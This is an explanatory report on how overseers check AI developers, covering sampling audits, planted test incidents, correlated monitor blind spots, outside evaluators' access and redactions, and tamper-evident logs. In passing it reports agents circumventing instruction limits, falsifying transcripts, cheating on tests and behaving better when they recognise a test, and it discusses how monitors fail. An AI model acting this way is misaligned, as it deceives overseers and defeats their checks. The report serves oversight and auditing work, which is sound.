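An overseer who can draw cases from a full list doesn't need a second source. It can take a random sample and check whether each case is in the developer's reports, as the back-checkers in Gujarat repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. If the developer left out a fraction f of the cases, a single check has a probability of 1 − f of finding nothing wrong. The chance that n checks find at least one omission is

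1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of cases are missing from the reports, 59 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Share of cases left out | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the full list, so 59 are enough whether the developer has 2,000 cases or two million. Back-checks can therefore find widespread omissions with little work, but they are much worse at finding rare ones. If three of the 141,000 records that Anthropic searched showed a break-in, an inspector reading at random would have to read about 89,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. The inspector would do better to concentrate on the riskiest kinds of work and keep a smaller random sample for the rest.

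The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every omission. If she recognises only half, she has a 78% chance of finding one in 59 checks and would need 119 checks to get back to 95%.

If n random checks find no omissions, the overseer can be 95% confident that the true omission rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three"). That limit is 5% after 60 clean checks and 1% after 300. METR had a small clean sample when it estimated the times of agents' actions. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and METR's figures were right to within a few minutes. By the rule of three, up to 15% of METR's estimates could still have been badly wrong, and its much larger test did find an error of about nine hours.

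Both rules assume that the inspector draws the sample and that the developer cannot predict it.

### Planting test incidents

An overseer can also test a reporting pipeline by putting known incidents into it. Airports do this with baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. At an AI developer, an inspector could plant transcripts of harmless, staged incidents among the real ones and count how many reach the people who should hear about them.

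Suppose the inspector plants 40 staged incidents and 26 come through. The catch rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 79%. If 13 real incidents came through in the same period, there were probably about 20 in total (13 / 0.65). The two ends of the interval give a range of 16 to 27.

Planting staged incidents can also show where reports get lost, because the inspector knows where each one started. A staged transcript tests whether the monitors notice it, while a staged alert skips the monitors and tests whether staff escalate it.

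The estimate will be wrong if people or monitors can tell staged incidents from real ones. Suppose they catch 90% of staged incidents but only 45% of real ones. An overseer who applied the 90% rate to 13 reports of real incidents would estimate that about 14 had occurred, when there were about 29. This error is more likely with AI monitors, since AI models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Basing staged incidents on real past ones, with the details changed, should make them harder to recognise as staged.

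The inspector can plant only the kinds of incident she thinks of. On the second visit, METR's search might have scored very well on planted examples of agents deceiving humans while missing the agents' attempts to deceive the automatic scorer. Planting would have been more useful on the third visit, when adding 50 altered transcripts would have shown roughly what share of the falsified entries the search caught.

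Planting staged incidents is also a poor way to learn what executives choose to disclose. Someone has to stop a staged incident before the company reports it to a regulator as real, and a company has no reason to hide an embarrassing event it knows is fake.

### Channels that fail together

A developer may tell an overseer that three separate monitors watch its agents. Suppose each misses 20% of incidents, independently of the others. Together they would miss only 0.8%. But if all three read the same log, and the log fails to record 5% of incidents, together they miss 5.8%. A fourth monitor reading the same log would lower that only to about 5.2%, and no number of such monitors could bring it below 5%.

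Monitors can also share blind spots. If two monitors each miss a fraction m of incidents, and their misses have a correlation of φ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always miss the same ones), the fraction that both miss is

m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

If two independent monitors each missed 10% of cases, both would miss the same case 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.39 between their misses, that would rise to 4.5%. If each missed 30%, the same correlation would raise their joint misses only from 9% to 17%. Correlation therefore increases joint misses by a larger factor when each monitor misses fewer cases.

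The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. He gave nine AI models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, he took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. He then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth, using a standard formula for k judges with an average correlation of φ between their errors:

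k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in about 9% of cases.

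Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern on questions with clearer answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set of 71 models and 42% of the time in another set of 349, at least about double the rate expected by chance. Related models agreed more often, and so did more accurate ones. An overseer who picks the best model from each company may therefore get less independence than they expect.

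*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. This suggests that overseers shouldn't rely on a majority vote of AI reviewers. If missing an incident could do serious harm, a person should check any case that even one reviewer flags, although this will produce more false alarms.

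Using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to difficult science questions with high confidence. The evidence is weak, since the test used only 46 questions and at least one comparison was not statistically significant. None of these experiments involved looking for misbehaviour in transcripts, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

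Researchers who use AI to check AI face the same difficulty. Allmendinger and colleagues had one Claude model classify their incidents and another independently classify a tenth of them. The two models agreed closely, but they could easily have made the same mistakes. A person also classified 100 of the incidents and agreed closely with the first model, which is a stronger check.

METR's completeness test used two records, but both came from OpenAI, and an OpenAI model did the tracing. Hugging Face kept its own logs of the attack, so those were more independent. The four developers' announcements about the break-ins from Irregular's test environment also shared an origin. If Irregular had missed a break-in, all four might have missed it too. An overseer could count the four announcements as one source, as the researchers in Bohol did with the official death records.

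## Outside testers, investigators and auditors

METR could measure how complete OpenAI's transcripts were only because OpenAI let METR's staff in and gave them a copy of the message board. Nearly every outside check on an AI developer starts with this kind of permission. An outsider who has it can test a model by setting it tasks, investigate an incident by working through the records, or audit a company by comparing its safety practices with its claims or a standard. How much the outsider can establish depends on who sets the scope, who selects the data, who pays and who can alter the report.

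### Testing a model

A tester relies less on the developer's records than an investigator does, because the test itself produces evidence. In 2024, the American and British government institutes ran their first joint pre-release test, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the non-expert cybersecurity tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. It did worse than human experts on biology research questions, but in some cases beat them once the institutes gave it bioinformatics software, so testing it without the software would have made it look less capable.

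Those results are long out of date, but American testing before release is still voluntary. A government institute pays its own staff and can publish findings a developer dislikes, as Britain's did when it described unsanctioned behaviour by an Anthropic model. But under a voluntary arrangement, it can't test a model the developer declines to hand over.

The version tested matters because a developer's most capable models may never go on sale. Anyone testing only OpenAI's public models that summer would have missed the unreleased research model that ran nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Even METR could not query that model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. A developer may also keep training a model after the test, in which case the results apply to a version that nobody uses.

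Testers also need to know which safeguards were on. Developers often add classifiers, separate software that blocks dangerous requests to a model. A test with the classifiers on measures what an ordinary user could get the model to do, while a test with them off measures what it could do for someone who had stolen it or bypassed the classifiers. OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity classifiers for the tests that led to the attack, and METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. When METR used the same model to analyse the attack, the classifiers interfered until OpenAI provided a version without them. An outsider with only the public product could have mistaken a blocked request for a lack of ability.

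Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of the runs it does. If it recognises three tests in four, a tester will see misbehaviour in only 1% of runs and has a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 runs. If the model recognised no tests, that chance would be under 2%.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI model to review GPT-5's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR's confidence in its own test therefore depended partly on what the developer told it.

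### Investigating an incident

Investigators study cases in which a model has already misbehaved, so they do not have to wonder whether it really would. However, the developer usually owns the records.

In their investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the ExploitGym tasks contributed to their misbehaviour. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the one about ExploitGym. It was a fair question, and the answer was yes. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into in the required way, and an impossible task gives an agent a strong incentive to look for a way to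 cheat. But this question was also the most likely of the seven to produce a mitigating explanation.

The agreement left out other questions METR had proposed, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why hundreds of them took assignments from strangers on a message board, but METR could not investigate that possibility. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The company formally set the period as June 26 to July 13, though nearly everything METR reviewed dated from July 7 or later.

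METR talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for more data, which it received on several occasions. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI based its own report partly on METR's findings, and METR neither saw nor checked that report before publication. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their findings independently.

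Even so, METR described the agents' instructions, which OpenAI's report had left out. According to METR, the instructions clearly limited the agents to one specified weakness and stated that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get around it.

### Auditing a company

An auditor may begin with the company's own claims, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR had seen an unredacted copy and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

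In May, METR (2026) was more critical of a different report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, but anyone who read only Anthropic's report would probably have trusted it more than the argument justified.

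Anthropic's case relied heavily on evidence that it had summarised but not published, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence while working with the company on other projects. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. A reader could easily assume that the review had covered that decision too.

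People use the word "audit" for anything from a brief review of documents to permanent inspection. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

1. The auditor examines particular systems for a limited time, with limited access, and takes much of what the company says on trust. This is roughly the best of current practice.
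2. The auditor sees more non-public information and examines how the company is run as well as its models.
3. Deeper and longer access lets the auditor depend less on the company's good faith.
4. The auditor checks the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive. This could provide enough assurance for an international treaty.

Brundage and colleagues treat Level 1 as a baseline and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The levels apply to the audit rather than the company, so a developer with a Level 1 audit may be safer than one with a Level 3 audit. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI resembles a Level 1 audit in length and in how much METR had to take on trust, although the scale was not designed for investigations of single incidents.

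### METR's terms of access in 2026

METR worked under three quite different sets of terms during the year.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and supplied non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

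METR's work at OpenAI began as a two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI invited METR back twice in August to deal with gaps in the data.

Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, outside assessors whose access is close to that of the developer's own staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms, which Anthropic announced on October 15. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

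| | Frontier Risk Report, May | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from agents used inside four companies | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Limits on scope | A set assessment period, February 16 to March 16 | Seven agreed questions and dates set by OpenAI | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
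| Access | Internal models, with their raw reasoning, and information from each company | Six days on site, with transcripts and a copy of the message board | Office space, company hardware, and internal systems much like those Anthropic's own risk teams use |
| Who selected the data | Each company | OpenAI, partly in response to METR's requests | METR, within the systems it can use |
| Control over the report | Companies approved any non-public evidence but could not veto the report | OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information | METR needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories |

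METR did not charge for any of this work. METR says that donations fund it and that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

In the May exercise, a company could also withdraw at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have told the public. METR calls this a silent exit, and it could distort a report. For example, if ten companies joined, four had a serious problem, and two of those four withdrew, the report would show the problem at 25% of the eight remaining companies, when the true figure was 40% of the original ten. The May report names four companies, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth withdrew.

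The right to leave also gives a company bargaining power, even if it never uses that right. In the May report, METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected its decision to offer the silent exit and made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR also calls the exercise a step forward, because some earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluation reports for a company's approval.

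METR made a similar admission in August about the OpenAI investigation. Its staff knew that an unwelcome report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR still stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

There is no reason to doubt that, and an organisation trying to mislead its readers would hardly have volunteered the information. But a reader can't tell which passages the concern affected. It would tend to make METR leave out or soften criticism of OpenAI, so the criticisms in the report are probably safer to rely on than the absence of criticism.

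### How redaction works

A redaction is the removal of information from an outside report at the request of the company the report is about. METR puts a redaction summary statement at the top of its reports to tell readers whether redactions matter to the conclusions. Without this statement, readers couldn't tell whether a gap in a report meant that the investigators had found nothing or that their findings had been removed at the company's request.

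According to the statement in the August report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the text. The statement therefore allows for important redactions, provided METR and OpenAI had found acceptable wording to tell readers about them. For example, a note explains that OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model behind most of the attack. METR's private report to the company quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases.

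The statement also depends on METR's view of what is important. In May, companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mention each removal because it did not consider them important enough. METR's judgement may well have been right, but readers can't check it.

A company can influence a report by commenting on drafts as well as by redacting it. OpenAI commented on METR's draft, and METR made corrections and changed the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these changes presumably improved the report. A summary statement about redactions doesn't cover them, and only someone with the earlier draft could judge their effect.

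### Anthropic's redactions in November

On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster progress would bring dangerous capabilities sooner and leave less time to prepare. Between August 12 and October 29, METR's staff interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models and figures on the computing power used in training.

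METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The clearest published evidence of the acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

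This engagement was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and had less favourable terms. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that METR submitted a report of roughly 100 pages and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The public version omits even the detailed description of what METR had seen.

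METR's redaction summary statement was therefore much longer than usual. The full statement appears in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's repost of the report. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important. It also said that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together.

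Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. This is a natural reading, but METR's doubts about the withheld evidence are a reason not to treat it as decisive. A second team with the same access might have reached a noticeably different estimate.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says Anthropic withheld exactly what is driving the acceleration partly because the information is commercially sensitive. It might also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right call but says it is still weighing the pros and cons.

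The roadmap argument is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to keep it from a government body that can protect secrets. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he would want lawmakers to see METR's full report. Overseers could then check METR's reasoning without informing Anthropic's competitors.

Despite the redactions, METR's access let it correct the public record, which someone with only the public version could not have done. METR compared the public version of the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

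Public and internal evidence differ partly because the public cannot see unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's higher figure includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. An overseer relying on published scores would therefore have underestimated the acceleration, even if every score was accurate.

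Access also helped METR discount some exaggerated evidence. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat service, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

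In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the details.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
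| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful behaviour) | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Analyses the internal workings of models to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

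Under its agreement, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing an employee's honest mistake, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the one source that might contradict its records. Employees may already be wary after the dismissal of three safety researchers.

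Other terms are better for Apollo. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Mowshowitz welcomes the projects and the choice of assessors but argues that the projects fall well short of Altman's promise. They are short pilots, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and the company limits whom they can talk to. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, called METR's part "extremely narrow".

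Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were still negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni is in a dispute with the company, but the published terms support his complaint about access.

In OpenAI's defence, there are no standard terms for this kind of work. OpenAI says it designed its procedures with the assessors' input to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It calls the agreements a first phase and plans another, longer project with Transluce in early 2027. It also has a preliminary agreement with METR for a broader study of its monitors.

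### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Both companies chose their own assessors, which can bias the results even if every assessor is honest. Suppose five qualified auditors would report 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 serious faults at the same developer, because some are stricter than others. An auditor picked at random would report 8 on average. A developer that knew their reputations could pick the one who would report 4.

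Anthropic sorts outside assessors into three tiers, which may add to the pressure on them. Those in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need permission to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only assessor in the third. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. CNA reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. Extending trust gradually is sensible, but it gives a reviewer in this position a reason not to annoy the company.

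There are several ways to make auditors more independent.

**Pooled funding.** Developers could pay into a common fund that hires the auditors, so that no auditor depends on one client's fee. Gujarat's experiment combined a central fund with other reforms, and false reports fell sharply. But METR takes no fees from developers and still found that concern about future access affected its decisions. A fund would do little to make an auditor independent if the auditor still needed the developer's permission for access.

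**Assigned auditors.** A regulator or an independent body could assign auditors to developers, so that developers couldn't pick the most lenient. This works best when there are many competent auditors. If only a handful can study an advanced model, some will already have worked for the company they are assigned to. Goodfire is an example of how complicated these ties can become. Mowshowitz notes that, according to The Information, OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

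**Liability insurance.** If the law made developers pay for the harm their models cause, and required them to insure against it, insurers would want accurate audits because they would bear the losses. But they would have no financial stake in losses above the policy's limit. If a policy pays at most $500 million, and the developer has a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million accident and a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 billion one, the insurer expects to pay $5 million a year for the smaller accident and $0.5 million for the larger. Society expects to lose $5 million and $10 million a year. The insurer would therefore have its auditors concentrate on the smaller accident, although the larger one accounts for two-thirds of the expected harm.

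**Government inspectors.** UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison holds for daily access, but a bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't send them away, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Government inspectors have weaknesses too. They need scarce skills that AI companies can pay more for, and an administration friendly to the industry could tell them to be lenient.

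There is also a case for letting developers choose their assessors. Developers have to share valuable secrets with an assessor, and they may show more to one they trust. OpenAI twice invited METR back and gave it far more data than it had first supplied. A company that saw its inspectors as opponents might have refused. A developer can also start at once, while a government may take years to set up an inspectorate.

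Guaranteed access seems more important than who pays the auditor. METR's two admissions concern its relationships with developers and its hopes for future cooperation, not money. If the law gave auditors a right of access, a harsh report would no longer put the next investigation at risk. Developers could keep paying auditors, just as American national banks pay fees that fund their own supervision.

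The day before Anthropic announced METR's access, METR asked developers generally for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, requests that apply regardless of who pays.

### Audit rules and commitments in December 2026

Developers are under some federal pressure to hire auditors, though no federal statute requires it. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had agreed to have outside auditors in place by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so auditors could start work a month before the standards for some of what they will examine are settled.

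The deadline also leaves open how thorough an audit has to be. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If OpenAI is right, a company can satisfy the accord without letting anyone check whether it follows its own safety policies.

California adopted an AI auditing law in September 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which would set federal rules, is still a proposal. Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with Congress. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would override significant parts of state law, so Mowshowitz was not convinced that passing it would be better than passing nothing. Calvin objected that it would also make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company from developing or releasing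 a model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to Calvin's wider criticism of the company by listing costly steps it had taken for safety, including supporting California's SB 53. A federal law with a similar override could still weaken California's rules, including those on auditing, before they have much effect.

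## Cryptographic and hardware evidence

When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November report, readers had to trust METR's account of what it had seen. Cryptography and special hardware can sometimes replace that trust by letting an overseer check a statement about a record, test or model that stays secret. These statements are narrow, for example that nobody has changed a file or that a particular model produced a particular answer.

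### Hashes and chained logs

A hash function turns any file into a number of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives 256 binary digits whether the file holds one word or a million transcripts. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different hash. SHA-256 is also designed to make it practically impossible to recover a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash.

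A developer can therefore use a hash to commit to a document without showing it. Suppose it lists 50 safety tests it is about to run and sends the overseer the hash of the list. When it later publishes the list with the results, the overseer hashes the published list and compares the two hashes. If the developer has dropped ten tests, the hashes will differ. This does some of what the FDA's register did for drug trials. If outsiders could guess what the document says, they could check their guesses by hashing them, so the developer has to add a long random number to the document before hashing it. The overseer also has to count the commitments it receives, because a developer could commit to several lists and reveal only the most flattering.

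In a chained log, each hash is computed from the new entry and the previous hash. Suppose a log records how many web forms an agent submits each day. A toy hash function adds the day's entry to the previous hash, multiplies the sum by 137 and keeps the last three digits. On Monday the agent submits 12 forms. The chain starts at zero, so the calculation is (0 + 12) × 137 = 1,644, and Monday's hash is 644. On Tuesday it submits 47, and (644 + 47) × 137 = 94,667, so Tuesday's hash is 667. Later, someone changes Monday's entry from 12 to 2.

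| Day | Forms submitted | Original hash | Hash after the change to Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12, changed to 2 | 644 | 274 |
| Tuesday | 47 | 667 | 977 |
| Wednesday | 30 | 489 | 959 |

An overseer who received 489 on Wednesday evening can recompute the chain from the altered log, get 959, and know that someone has changed an entry. This check requires her own copy of the latest hash. If the developer holds the only copy, it can replace all three hashes with the ones in the right-hand column, and the altered log will look consistent.

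The toy function is easy to cheat, because changing Wednesday's entry to 720 as well would bring the last hash back to 489. With SHA-256, finding such an entry should take around 2²⁵⁶ guesses, far more than any computer could make.

The chain shows only that the log hasn't changed since the overseer received the hash. If the agent submits 20 forms on Thursday and the software fails to record them, every hash will still be correct. The chain also preserves false entries, so it would not have helped with transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified before anyone hashed them.

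One partial remedy is for a separate system, such as the software that assigns processors to agents, to give each run a serial number, so that a missing number would reveal a missing transcript. But the developer usually controls that system too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers devices that monitor AI chips separately, which could record activity the developer's own logs leave out. Many of the technologies the paper discusses don't exist yet.

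A related structure, the Merkle tree, lets an overseer spot-check records using little data. The developer hashes its records in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, which it sends to the overseer. To prove that a record was in the set, the developer shows the record and one neighbouring hash from each level. For the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned, each proof would need 29 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte. An overseer could ask for 59 transcripts at random and be sure that the developer had fixed their contents before they were chosen.

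Hashing takes almost no compute compared with running a model, and at least one vendor already sells chained logs. Flux Point Studios advertises a service that links an AI system's events in a hash chain and posts a summary hash to a public blockchain, so that anyone can keep a copy. It puts the fee at 0.2 to 0.3 ADA, a cryptocurrency, per posting.

### Tests inside a protected processor

A hash identifies a model file, but it doesn't show that anyone ran a test on that file. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) links the test to the file by using a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. The chip can also produce an attestation, a statement of which software it has loaded, signed with a secret key that nobody can extract.

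An attested audit works as follows.

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The protected environment starts up, and the chip signs a statement of what it is running. The developer and the auditor check the signature.
3. The developer sends in its model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted. Neither sees the other's material.
4. The environment runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to the score. It publishes this statement in a public log.
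5. Later, a customer sends a question to a model in another protected environment, which checks that the model's hash matches the audited one and signs the answer.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Amazon's hardware and tested Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters, or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They had to compress the model to fit the available memory. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU).

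The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of running the model on a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary, unprotected processor. In the paper's results, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected environment and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

Compression also lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test, from 58.9% to 51.4%. An attestation can prove that one model is a compressed version of another, but the overseer still has to judge whether results from testing the compressed model are good enough evidence about the uncompressed one.

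The overseer also has to trust the maker of the chip. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that this includes trusting the maker's secret keys and software, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from its physical behaviour. Researchers have broken several such protections. Running the audit on chips from two makers would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in either chip could then leak the model.

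The attestation doesn't show whether the test was good or whether the model recognised it as a test. A developer might also rerun an audit until it got a good score. The public log would normally expose this, but the design doesn't guard against someone shutting the machine down, so a developer could perhaps stop a run that was going badly before it published anything.

Companies already use this kind of hardware, mainly to keep data private. Apple's cloud service for AI requests works on similar principles, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools for protecting model weights and users' data. Attested safety audits are still at the prototype stage.

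### How to check a calculation without repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it doesn't require a trusted chip. For example, it can show, without revealing the model's weights, that the model with a given fingerprint gives a certain answer to a certain question.

The checker doesn't have to repeat the calculation, because random checks can expose a wrong result cheaply. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims the following, where a semicolon starts a new row:

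[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, and multiplies both sides by the vector (1, 3). On the left, multiplying by the second matrix gives (23, 31), and multiplying that by the first gives (85, 193). On the right, multiplying the claimed answer by (1, 3) also gives (85, 193). If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the right side would have been (85, 196), and the checker would have caught the error.

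The check saves no work on matrices this small, but with 10,000 rows and columns it takes 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion for the usual method. If the checker draws each random number from 1,000 possibilities, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, and repeating the check lowers that chance.

Proof systems for AI use more elaborate checks of this kind. To keep the weights secret, the provider commits to all the numbers in the calculation and then disguises any it has to reveal. It also derives the "random" choices from a hash of its commitments, so it can't choose them itself and the checker doesn't need to be present.

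### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) introduced FlashProve, a system of this kind. A provider publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights and attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the reply can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

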